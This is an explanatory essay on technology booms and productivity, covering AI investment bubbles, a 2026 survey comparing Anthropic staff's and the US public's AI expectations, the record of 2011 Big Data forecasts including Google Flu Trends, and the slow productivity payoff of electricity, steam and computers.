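EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) distinguishes a bubble in share prices from overbuilding in the real economy, though it says the two usually occur together. It adds that suppliers can fail while the wider economy continues to benefit from what they built. A forecast of a technology's usefulness can therefore be right even when a forecast of investors' profits is wrong. Fibre investors were badly wrong about revenue in 2002, even though the predicted huge growth in internet traffic did happen. What survives a bust depends on what investors bought. Railway embankments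 and buried fibre can last for decades, but data-centre chips become outdated within years.

### Paying for a small chance of a large payoff

An investor can be right to buy something that will probably become worthless. For example, a $1 million stake in a start-up might pay $15 million if the technology works and nothing if it doesn't. If the technology has a 10% chance of working, the expected payoff is 0.1 × $15 million = $1.5 million, so the stake is worth buying for anyone who can afford to lose the money.

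If a trial then goes well and raises the chance of success to 40%, the stake is worth $6 million. If the next trial fails, the stake is worth nothing. The price was correct at every point given what investors knew, even though a chart of it quadrupling and then collapsing looks like a mania. But this argument depends on the 10% estimate being accurate. If the true chance was only 5%, the expected payoff was $750,000 and the investor overpaid, so promoters have a strong incentive to exaggerate the odds.

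Pastor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, apply similar reasoning to whole markets. At first, a new technology is used on a small scale and its productivity is uncertain. Investors can spread their money over many other assets, so they demand little compensation for the risk. Good news raises expected profits, and stock prices climb. As the whole economy becomes likely to adopt the technology, everyone's income starts to depend on it. Investors can no longer avoid the risk by holding other assets, so they will pay less for the same expected profits. This can push prices down even when the technology succeeds.

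In this model, people can see a bubble afterwards but could not have predicted it. The model produces a rise and fall for technologies that the economy adopts, and historians study railways and the internet because they were adopted. Pastor and Veronesi found support for their predictions in US data on railways from 1830 to 1861 and on the internet from 1992 to 2005. According to Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025), theirs was among the most successful attempts to improve on the explanation that "investors went crazy".

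However, the result depends on the model fixing in advance the date when the economy decides whether to switch to the new technology. If firms can switch whenever it suits them, bubbles arise less naturally. The theory also does not explain the false claim about internet traffic. Investors who believed the claim may have calculated sensibly, and uncertainty about the future can justify a high price. But the claim was about the present, and researchers with access to traffic data could show at the time that it was wrong.

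### The gap between an AI company's staff and the public

In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked its own staff and US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. The last two rows of the table come from a Korean summary of the full report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

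| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (US adults who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 (US workers) | 5% | Over half |
| Average share of my working hours that AI could cover by 2030 (US workers) | 28% | 75% |
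| Median growth of US GDP in 2030 implied by the answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The surveys of 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults differed in ways that affect the comparison, but none of these differences comes close to explaining the 52-point gap. The adults came from an online panel that people choose to join. They could answer "don't know", and the analysis left out the 12% to 21% who did, depending on the question. If that range applies to the question about Nobel-level discovery, the 39% who said yes were only 31% to 34% of all the adults asked. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. When the polling firm repeated the survey with other US adults in September, the 39% figure rose to 44%.

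Staff may be better informed. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees did. Individual employees also produced more after they adopted new AI tools. People who see this every day have evidence about the pace of change that most of the public lacks.

Selection and self-interest could produce the same gap. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity and now worth $1 trillion on the stock market. People who thought powerful AI was far off had less reason to join. Employees who own shares also gain if investors expect rapid progress, and the company began presenting its share offering to investors on 10 November, three months after the survey (Anthropic, *Announcements*). One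 employee's survey answer hardly affects the share price, so self-interest would influence answers mainly by making optimistic beliefs more comfortable to hold.

Surveys of other AI specialists only partly help. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described a large gap between a wary public and optimistic AI experts in an interview with Wiblin, so the gap is not unique to Anthropic. But experts at other organisations also chose to work on AI, and many earn their living from it. Believing AI will be good for people is also different from expecting it to advance quickly.

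The staff's inside knowledge is most relevant to what AI can do and how much time it saves at a company that has reorganised around it. It is much weaker evidence about how fast hospitals, builders or local governments will follow. The GDP figures in the table need particular care because Anthropic's researchers calculated them by putting each person's answers into an economic model, rather than asking respondents to forecast growth. Even the public's answers imply growth more than twice the 2.5% that the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected for 2030.

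Researchers can soon begin to test some of this by scoring the survey's answers for 2027. The survey asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. If staff prove right on several tasks where the public expected too little, that would strengthen the case that staff have better information. One correct answer would be weak evidence, since colleagues who share a view will all be right or wrong together.

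Anthropic could measure selection by surveying new employees before they start and again a year later. If their first answers already match those of existing staff, selection explains much of the gap. If their expectations rise only after they have worked with the tools, experience or the influence of colleagues is more likely. Researchers could test for self-interest by surveying people at other companies who use AI just as heavily but own no shares in its developers. If they expect the same progress as Anthropic's staff, share ownership is probably not the main cause.

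## Big Data: what was forecast in 2011 and what was achieved

Big Data means sets of digital records that are too large, too varied or too fast-changing for ordinary database software, and the methods for analysing them. Examples include the searches people type into Google, the positions of mobile phones and the readings of sensors in a factory. There is no fixed size at which data become "big", since a collection that strained a database in 2001 may fit on a phone today. People also used the term loosely for basing a firm's decisions on records instead of intuition, which a firm can do with a spreadsheet. Much of the evidence about Big Data's economic value is about this older and simpler practice.

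### The claims of 2008 and 2011

In a June 2008 essay, *The End of Theory*, Chris Anderson, then editor of the technology magazine Wired, made one of the boldest claims about Big Data. He argued that with enough data, scientists could look for correlations instead of proposing explanations and testing their predictions. He pointed to Google, which matched advertisements to web pages without any theory of what either was about. *The End of Theory?* (2008), a reply from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, called the essay "a new low point" for Wired's accuracy.

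The best-known economic figures came from the McKinsey Global Institute's May 2011 report, *Big data: The next frontier for innovation, competition, and productivity*. McKinsey estimated that Big Data could create $300 billion a year in value in US health care, about two thirds of it by reducing spending, and €250 billion a year in Europe's public sector. It also estimated that a retailer that used data fully could raise its operating margin by more than 60%, for example from 5% of sales to over 8%.

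These were estimates of potential, not forecasts. McKinsey also gave a figure that is easier to check, saying that by 2018 the United States could be short of 140,000 to 190,000 people with deep analytical skills. In August 2018, LinkedIn estimated a national shortage of about 152,000 people with data science skills. LinkedIn counted a broader set of skills, so the close match may be partly luck, but McKinsey was at least right that employers would struggle to hire.

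Sceptics already doubted the economic claims about Big Data when McKinsey published its report. They saw limited potential beyond a few famous cases, such as Google's search engine and online advertising. Just before publication, The New York Times (2011) wrote that McKinsey was siding with the optimists.

### McKinsey's scorecard after five years

In December 2016 McKinsey returned to its estimates in *The age of analytics* and judged how much of the value each area had captured.

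| Area | Potential estimated in 2011 | Share captured by 2016 | Main barriers, according to McKinsey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based services | $100 billion or more in revenue for providers, up to $700 billion in value for users | 50–60% | Too few people worldwide had smartphones with GPS |
| US retail | Operating margins up by more than 60% | 30–40% | Shortage of analysts, data held in separate departments |
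| Manufacturing | Product development costs down by up to 50% | 20–30% | Data stuck in old IT systems, sceptical managers |
| EU public sector | €250 billion a year | 10–20% | Shortage of analysts, data held in separate agencies |
| US health care | $300 billion a year | 10–20% | Need to prove clinical benefit, systems that could not share data |

In health care, 10% to 20% of the 2011 figure of $300 billion is $30 billion to $60 billion a year, or 1% to 2% of what Americans spent on health in 2016. If read as a forecast for 2016, the 2011 figure was too high by a factor of five to ten. The figure for location services was too high by a factor of less than two.

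The percentages are rough because they rest on interviews with experts, who had to estimate how much of a hypothetical total had been achieved, and because McKinsey was assessing its own forecast. An error in the original total would also change the percentages. If the true potential in US health care was only $150 billion, the same savings would be 20% to 40% of it. The ranking of the five areas is probably more reliable than the numbers, because the barriers in the table explain it well. Location services mainly needed people to buy phones, while hospitals and government agencies had to change how they worked.

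McKinsey denied that it had overhyped the potential of big data in 2011. It argued that the potential had grown since then because data, computing power and methods had all improved. The denial may be correct, since a slow start does not rule out a large potential. But no result in 2016 could have refuted it, as is true of any estimate of potential.

### What official productivity figures can show

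McKinsey also expressed some of its estimates as productivity growth of about 0.7 percentage points a year in US health care, 0.5 in Europe's public sector and 0.5 to 1.0 in US retail. Based on the scorecard, if productivity gains were proportional to the value captured, they would have been about 0.1 points a year in health care and 0.15 to 0.4 in retail.

US statistics show no sign of a general acceleration in productivity growth. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew by about 3% a year between 1995 and 2004 but only a little over 1% a year between 2011 and 2019. In manufacturing, it barely grew in the second period. Retail did better, but the shift to online shopping and the spread of self-service checkouts could also explain that. Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran (2021), in *The Power of Prediction*, accept that spending on data and analytics had not yet raised aggregate productivity.

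These figures rule out a very large early effect from Big Data, unless something else was holding productivity down. They cannot show how large the effect was, because nobody knows how productivity would have grown without Big Data. An effect of 0.1 points a year is also smaller than many routine revisions to the statistics.

Official accounts are not designed for answering the question either. Economists can use them to divide growth among industries, or among labour, capital and TFP. For example, the technology policy think tank ITIF (2019) reported that manufacturing contributed 0.34 percentage points of the 2.38% annual growth in US GDP between 1987 and 2016. But the accounts have no entry for better decisions, so any gain from better decisions is mixed in with everything else that affects TFP.

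Some gains would not appear in economic statistics at all. A free phone map can save someone an hour without adding anything to GDP, and most of the value McKinsey expected from location data was of this kind. Government services have no market price, so statisticians often value them at their cost. If an agency does the same work with 10% fewer staff, its measured output can fall along with its wage bill.

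For most of this period, statisticians also counted much of the work of building a database as an everyday expense rather than an investment. Calderon and Rassier (2022) made an experimental estimate of the investment left out of the accounts. They used online job advertisements to judge how much time workers in each occupation spend producing data for their own employers, then added up the costs. By this measure, US businesses invested $84 billion in their own data in 2002 and $186 billion in 2021, an average increase of 4.2% a year.

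The whole US economy grew at about the same rate in current dollars, so there is no sign here of an investment boom to match the excitement of 2011. However, Calderon and Rassier value data at the cost of producing them. If sensors and storage became cheaper, firms may have collected far more data for the same money.

### Why a few firms captured most of the value

The companies that gained most from Big Data, such as Google, Facebook and Amazon, had advantages that a hospital or a parts manufacturer lacked. They collected data automatically whenever someone used their services, and their software could act on a prediction without a person's approval. When Google's system predicts that a reader will click on an advertisement, it shows the advertisement and records within seconds whether the reader clicks. In a hospital, a doctor has to notice the system's warning that a patient will fall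 ill, believe it and act on it, and the result may take months.

Company size also mattered, because a prediction system costs about the same to build whether it guides a thousand decisions or a billion. Suppose a system costs $2 million a year and increases the money a company makes from the decisions it guides by 1%. A company that makes $5 billion a year from those decisions would gain $50 million, but one that makes $50 million would gain only $500,000 and lose money on the system.

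US health care shows that having digital data is not enough. In 2008 fewer than one in ten hospitals had a basic electronic record system, but by 2015 more than four in five did, helped by billions of dollars in federal subsidies. Yet in 2016 McKinsey put health care at the bottom of its scorecard. The systems hospitals had bought often could not exchange records with each other. Many hospitals were also paid for each treatment, so a hospital that used data to keep patients healthy could lose revenue while the insurer kept the savings.

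### Google Flu Trends

For several years, Google Flu Trends was the standard example of what Big Data could do. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the percentage of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to two weeks. People with symptoms search the internet straight away, so in 2008 Google began using 45 search terms to estimate the CDC's figure without the delay.

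In February 2013, the journal *Nature* reported that Google's flu estimates were more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the problem had started much earlier, with estimates too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

They also compared Google's service with a much cheaper method, which projected the CDC's own late figures forward to the current week. The average errors, in percentage points of doctor visits, were:

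- Google Flu Trends alone: 0.486
- the projection from late CDC figures: 0.311
- the two combined: 0.232

A simple calculation with old official data beat Google's estimates, but adding Google's data to that calculation reduced its error by a quarter. The searches added useful information, though much less than the publicity suggested, because the old data already supplied most of what forecasters needed.

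Lazer and colleagues gave two main reasons for the failure. The first was that Google's engineers had looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched just 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many terms, some will match by chance: if only one unrelated term in 100,000 did, there would be 500 false matches. The engineers found that searches about high school basketball tracked the flu, because both peak in winter, and removed them by hand. The first version of the service missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season.

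Google was also changing its search engine. In June 2011 it announced that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have increased flu-related searches without more people being ill. Lazer and colleagues thought these changes were a more likely cause than the usual explanation, a media panic about flu, because a panic in one winter could not explain two years of overestimates. They could not prove it because Google never published its search terms.

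The case is a good argument against Anderson's view. A correlation found without an explanation may hold for years and then fail, and nobody will know what change to look out for.

Later research was more favourable to the service. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, pointed out that earlier critics had compared it with final CDC figures, which health officials do not have at the time because some clinics report late. The right comparison is with the CDC's first, incomplete release. Google's average squared error was still two and a half times as large as that release's, even excluding the winter of 2012–13, when its estimates were far off. But Kandula and Shaman corrected each estimate using the previous three weeks of data from both sources, which reduced the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more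 accurate than the CDC's first release. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (2014) had reported similar benefits from combining the two sources, with errors 16% to 53% lower than those of estimates based on past flu levels alone.

Google closed the service in 2015. Its developers had proposed it as a supplement to official monitoring, and it could have worked in that role. Observers who treated it as a replacement expected too much of it, while others wrongly concluded that the data were worthless.

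### What data did for individual firms

Studies of individual firms can avoid some of the problems with national statistics, because researchers can compare firms that use data heavily with similar firms that do not. In *Strength in Numbers*, Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Kim (2011) did this for 179 large, publicly traded US companies. They estimated how much each company should produce given its materials, equipment and staff, and found that output and productivity were 5% to 6% higher than expected at companies that had adopted data-driven decision-making.

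Productive companies may have more money to spend on data. Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Kim tried to rule this out with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to adopt a practice but do not affect its productivity in any other way. The results suggested that using data raised productivity. But it is hard to verify that a factor has no other effect on productivity, since a company that adopts new practices easily may also be well run in other respects. The survey also recorded each company's practices only once, in 2008, so the researchers could not observe what happened when a company changed its practices.

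*The Rapid Adoption of Data-Driven Decision-Making* (Brynjolfsson and McElheran, 2016) used a much larger US Census Bureau survey of manufacturing plants. It counted a plant as data-driven only if the plant had plenty of data and used them heavily, tracked at least ten performance indicators, and set both short-term and long-term targets. The share that met this definition rose from 11% in 2005 to 30% in 2010, although managers reported the 2005 practices from memory five years later. In 2010, the share was 34% among plants owned by multi-site firms and 15% among single-site firms. Plants with more employees, more computers and more graduates were also more likely to adopt.

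Data-driven plants might also be better managed. MIT IDE (2017), a research brief on this work from the university's digital economy initiative, describes separating the effects of data use and good management as a serious difficulty. The companion paper, *Data in Action* (2016), partly addressed this by following more than 18,000 plants over time and comparing changes within each plant, which removes the effect of any permanent advantage, such as a good location. Plants that adopted data-driven decision-making during the period had value added about 3% higher on average. Hiring a better manager in the same years could still distort the result.

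Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran surveyed more than 30,000 plants about their use of predictive analytics, statistical models that forecast things like demand or production. Plants were legally required to respond, so the sample was less likely to consist of enthusiasts. Productivity was 1% to 3% higher at plants that used predictive analytics, equivalent to $464,000 to $918,000 in extra sales. Productivity rose only after plants adopted the technology, and plants that used it more often gained more. The researchers also used government rules that require some plants to collect data, because these rules push a plant towards analytics whether or not it is already productive.

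Nearly all the gains from predictive analytics went to plants that also had a large stock of IT, many educated workers or a production process designed for a steady, efficient flow. More than 70% of plants were already using some predictive analytics in 2010, so adoption was much more widespread than the benefits.

The estimated gain fell from 5–6% to 3% and then to 1–3% as samples became larger and methods stricter. The decline may be a correction, since early estimates from small samples are often too high, or it may reflect differences in the practices the three studies measured. Erik Brynjolfsson worked on all three, so evidence from other teams is valuable. *The Analytical Firm*, a British study, cites a survey of UK companies in which those that relied most on data were twice as likely as the average company to report large gains from information about their online customers. The survey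 also links data use to gains, but companies' opinions of their own projects are weaker evidence than production records.

Gains of this size are useful to a plant but barely noticeable in national output. If 70% of plants became 1% to 3% more productive, manufacturing output would rise by 0.7% to 2.1%. Manufacturing is about 11% of the US economy, so this would be a one-time increase in GDP of 0.1% to 0.2%. Many of the plants adopted the technology before 2011, so part of the gain came before McKinsey made its estimates. The results are therefore consistent with both the success stories of individual firms and the flat national figures.

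None of the three studies measured Big Data in the strict sense. A plant can track ten indicators on a whiteboard, for example, without a very large dataset. The studies provide good evidence that firms gain from using data well, but little evidence on whether very large datasets add much more.

### Robin Hanson's pipe argument

The economist Robin Hanson published *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2016, when companies were turning from Big Data to deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. He compared deep learning to an invention in plumbing. An invention that makes all pipes cheaper could be worth an enormous amount. One that helps only with the very largest pipes makes for impressive demonstrations but is worth much less, because most of the value of pipes is in small ones.

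Hanson thought that deep learning was suited to large prediction problems because it needs a lot of data and expensive specialists, while most firms' predictions are small problems with small datasets. A computer scientist had told him that most firms asking for advanced AI really needed linear regression, a basic statistical method, on cleaned-up data. People who worked on such projects overwhelmingly agreed. Hanson heard that most attempts to use the new methods in ordinary business produced less value than the old methods would have. Managers were following a fashion and neglecting the more important work of deciding what to predict and cleaning the data.

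Hanson considered self-driving cars a plausible exception to this argument, but thought that even replacing most drivers within a few decades would be no faster than past automation. Ten more jobs of that size would have to disappear in the same period to show that this time was different, and even that would fall short of the 47% of US jobs that Frey and Osborne had described as at risk. Hanson thought that if a change that large were coming, the prediction industry would already be earning huge new revenues and its share prices would be much higher. He concluded that the boom would soon end.

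No such bust followed. The market value of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for deep learning, rose from under $60 billion at the end of 2016 to more than $3 trillion in mid-2024. Share prices can be wrong, but Hanson had named them as a sign to watch for, and this rise was the opposite of what he predicted.

For years, Hanson was right about ordinary business predictions. Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran note that few US firms were using machine learning in 2018. In 2022, Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues tested deep learning against older methods based on decision trees, using 45 datasets laid out like spreadsheets. The older methods were still better on tables of about 10,000 rows and needed much less computing power. But in January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a deep-learning model that beat the older methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows and took seconds to run.

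TabPFN's developers had trained it in advance on millions of artificial datasets, so a user needs neither a large dataset nor a specialist to train a model. Language models also spread the cost of development, because a developer can pay for a model once and sell access to everyone. Hanson's argument works if every firm has to build its own system. If a system costs $500,000 and saves a firm $50,000 a year for three years, no firm should build one. But if one developer spends $500 million on a general model and 100,000 firms each save $50,000 a year with it, the firms save $5 billion in the first year.

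Hanson also predicted in 2016 that the technology would not remake the world economy within two decades. It is too early to judge that prediction, which runs to 2036. His point about neglected data preparation has held up well, because McKinsey reported it among the barriers in 2016.

### How far the precedent applies to generative AI

Companies that want generative AI to work with their own records face many of the obstacles that held back Big Data. An assistant that answers questions about a firm's contracts will give wrong answers if half of them are out of date or stored in another department's system that it can't access. The firm also has to decide which employees may see which documents. Hospitals still have to show that a tool helps patients. A prediction or a draft saves little if three managers have to approve it as before. Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran found that even over five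 years, plants were slow to build up the IT and skilled staff they needed to benefit from analytics. These are examples of complementary investment, the spending a technology needs before it becomes productive.

A Big Data project usually needed a statistician and a programmer, whereas anyone who can write a question can start using a chatbot. But users still have to recognise wrong answers, which can require as much expertise as doing the task themselves.

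Much generative AI also works without the user preparing any data. A lawyer can paste in a contract and ask for a summary, because the developer has already trained the model on vast amounts of text. In 2011 a retailer had to merge years of records from its tills, website and loyalty cards before it could learn from them. The Big Data precedent is therefore probably too pessimistic for tasks that need only the document in front of the user. It is a better guide to projects that depend on an organisation's internal records.

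Consumers can adopt generative AI without waiting for an employer. In McKinsey's scorecard, location services, which relied most on consumers, captured the largest share of their potential, and the two areas that relied on hospitals and public agencies captured the smallest. If the same pattern holds, generative AI will spread quickly in private life and among individual workers, and slowly through large institutions. Part of its early value will also be missing from GDP, as the value of free maps was.

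Generative AI can also do a wider range of tasks than Big Data. Big Data projects mostly produced predictions, such as which customer would leave or which machine would break, and a person then had to act on them. Generative AI can write the letter to the customer or the code for the machine, and AI agents can carry out several steps in a row. The possible gain is larger because these tools can do work that never involved prediction. Firms still need to reorganise, though, and with so many possible uses, it is harder for managers to know in advance which will be profitable.

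Defenders of the original forecasts can argue that Big Data succeeded so thoroughly that people stopped using the name. Gartner moved it from the peak of its emerging-technologies chart towards the trough in 2014 and dropped it in 2015, saying it had become part of many other technologies. Firms kept storing and analysing more data under labels such as analytics, data science and machine learning, so the disappearance of the name is not evidence that Big Data failed.

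Large datasets also helped make modern AI possible, so a forecast in 2016 that they had little more to offer would have been far too pessimistic. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin after training on 1.2 million labelled photographs, which persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning. About 60% of the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020 came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Even Anderson's claim looks better for language than it did for flu, because programs that learned from huge collections of text translate far better than those that linguists built from grammar rules.

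The success of language models does little to support McKinsey's 2011 estimates, which concerned the value that hospitals, shops, factories and governments could get from analysing their own records. Language models learned mostly from public web pages and books, and their largest returns came later, from products McKinsey had not described. Counting every later benefit of AI as a success for Big Data would make it impossible for any forecast about Big Data to fail.

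## Why electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity

Technologies before Big Data also spread through companies while national productivity hardly rose. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," and the mismatch became known as the Solow paradox. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Factories had taken about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first put the motors in buildings designed for steam and only later built factories designed for electricity.

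### From one motor per factory to one per machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines in a typical nineteenth-century factory. The engine or wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

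Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. Most early users replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now get its power from a dam some distance away, but the factory floor had not changed.

In the 1890s some manufacturers began dividing their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. They could then switch off a department that had no work, and typically used 20% to 25% less coal. But fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of the total.

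A few manufacturers were already giving each machine its own motor. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against this except for the largest machines, because separate motors needed five to seven times as much total capacity as one shared motor. The benefit came from the factory's layout, because owners could place machines in the order of the work, move one without stopping the others, and run cranes where the shafts had been. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers.

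Engineers had an estimate of the possible gain from electric motors long before it appeared in national statistics. In 1899, these motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machines. Even if they had raised output by 30% wherever they were used, manufacturing output would have been less than 1.5% higher. Their share of power rose to 25% in 1909, just over half in 1919 and 78% in 1929. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

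### Why owners kept their old factories

David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. Suppose that producing a batch of goods costs $100 in a steam-driven factory that the owner has already paid for. A new electric factory would cost $80 per batch to run plus $30 for the building and machines, or $110 in total, so the owner should keep the old factory. A competitor without a factory should choose electricity if a new steam-driven factory would cost $125 per batch, made up of $100 to run it and $25 to build it. Electricity can therefore be the better choice for every new factory and still take decades to replace steam in the old ones.

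Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, when large regional utilities replaced many factories' own generators. Investment conditions were good in the 1920s, and firms built many new factories. These often had a single storey, and their walls and roofs were lighter because they no longer had to support shafts.

Motors were only one cause of the surge in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, so employers hired more carefully and kept workers for longer. Henry Ford's assembly-line methods were also spreading. A rough calculation suggests that electric motors alone explain less than half of the increase. If every factory that used electricity in 1929 had gained 30% during the decade, manufacturing productivity would have risen by about 24%, but TFP rose by 76%. Motors could explain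 half or more only if later factories gained far more than the ones Crocker described.

### Steam took longer, computers less time

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, estimates that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The working-paper version, Crafts (2003), gives its contribution to annual growth in labour productivity:

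| Period | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

About two thirds of the contribution in the peak period came from railways.

Steam's delay had a different cause from the one David described for electricity. Early steam engines were not good enough for most uses. To do the same work, a Watt engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal, a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century burned 5, and an engine of the early twentieth century burned 2. In Manchester's textile mills, steam power cost the same per horsepower in 1830 as in 1800, but its cost had fallen 60% by 1870. A forecaster in 1800 would therefore have learned most from watching the engines improve. By 1900, changes in how people built factories would have been a better guide.

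Computers had a larger measured effect than steam, and it came sooner. Economists estimate how much a type of equipment contributes to labour productivity growth by multiplying its share of national income by the growth in the amount of equipment per hour worked. Crafts gives such estimates for US businesses outside farming, based on work by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. Between 1974 and 1990, computers, software and telecommunications equipment accounted for 3.3% of income, and the amount per hour worked grew by about 12% a year, which added 0.41 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. Productivity gains in making the equipment added another 0.27 points. Together these made up half of labour productivity growth, which was only 1.36% a year.

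By this measure, computers were already in the productivity statistics when Solow wrote. People had trouble seeing their effect because the rest of the economy was contributing so little. Crafts suggests that the real paradox may be that people expected so much of computers so soon. But the method assumes that firms get their money's worth from equipment, so it would attribute growth to computers even if many firms had bought them and hardly used them.

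From 1996 to 2001 the contribution of computers and related equipment reached 1.79 points a year, out of total growth of 2.43%, enough to account for the whole acceleration since 1974–90. Anyone who had told sceptics in 1987 to wait seemed to have been right, but the faster growth ended around 2004. Syverson (2022) reports in a set of slides, *The Productivity J-Curve*, that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of the 32 OECD countries examined. By contrast, David and Wright describe the 1920s as the start of an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. A forecaster in 2000 who expected computers to follow electricity in bringing decades of high growth would have overshot badly.

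### The S-curve and its unknown ceiling

Economists have described the spread of technologies with S-shaped curves since Zvi Griliches studied hybrid corn on American farms in 1957. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, give the standard version, the logistic curve, which Campani and Vaglio also used for research papers. In simpler notation, it is:

Y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

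Y(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology at time t, and e is about 2.718. K is the ceiling, the share that will eventually adopt it. The speed of adoption is b, and a moves the whole curve earlier or later. Adoption grows fastest at t = −a/b, when it reaches half its ceiling.

Electric motors in US factories followed this curve fairly closely when measured by their share of the power driving machines instead of the share of factories with a motor. The table uses a ceiling of 100%, a midpoint in 1919 and b = 0.12.

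| Year | Actual share of power | Share on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 8% |
| 1909 | 25% | 23% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 50% |
| 1929 | 78% | 77% |

On this curve it takes about 37 years to get from 10% to 90%.

Such a curve is easy to fit afterwards, but at the start forecasters cannot tell how high the ceiling is. Two technologies could each have 1% of potential users today and the same speed, b = 0.5 a year, but eventually level off at 20% and 80%. After two years they would have 2.5% and 2.7%, a difference that most surveys could not detect. After ten years they would have 18% and 52%. Rapid early growth is therefore good evidence that a technology is spreading but very weak evidence about how far it will spread.

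### Arrival and intensive use

An adoption curve doesn't show how intensively people in a country use a technology, so some economists estimate this separately from when the technology arrived there.

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, a delay they call the adoption lag. Records of first use are often missing, so they inferred adoption dates from how use grew later. Use typically grows steeply just after a technology arrives and then more slowly, so a country where use is still climbing steeply probably adopted the technology recently. The working-paper version, Comin and Hobijn (2008), estimates that steam and motor ships were adopted in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959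 in Nigeria. The method gave plausible and precise estimates for only about two thirds of country-technology pairs, so the averages are more reliable than any single date.

Lags have become much shorter. In the 2008 version, the average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later, and this acceleration began long before computers. Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies. They estimate an average lag of 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. But solar power took 56 years, counting from the first silicon cell in 1954, and electric cars took 37, so recent inventions do not always spread quickly. The 4G figure is based on how many people live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it.

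Intensity of use has not caught up in the same way. On average, developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as advanced economies do, according to Fink and colleagues. Mobile networks are an exception. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, treats late arrival and low intensity as separate shifts of a country's diffusion curve, the first to the right and the second downward. A country can therefore get a technology early and still gain little from it.

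Even after a technology reaches a country, it can take decades to spread. American manufacturers had electric motors in 1883, but motors did not supply half of factory power until about 1919. A forecaster who expected large economic gains to start in 1883 would have been more than thirty years too early. Adoption lags do not measure this wait between first use and widespread use, so the short lags for recent technologies do not show that productivity will now rise within a few years of an invention.

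### Hidden investment and the J-curve

Between first using a technology and seeing large gains from it, firms may invest heavily in ways that statisticians do not count as investment. Statisticians usually treat months spent redesigning work around new software as an everyday expense, even though the firm will benefit for years. They treated much of the work of building databases the same way.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how this distorts measured productivity. At first, measured productivity is too low because output figures leave out part of what employees produce. Later, it grows too fast because the new ways of working help produce goods but aren't counted as inputs. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, roughly like the letter J.

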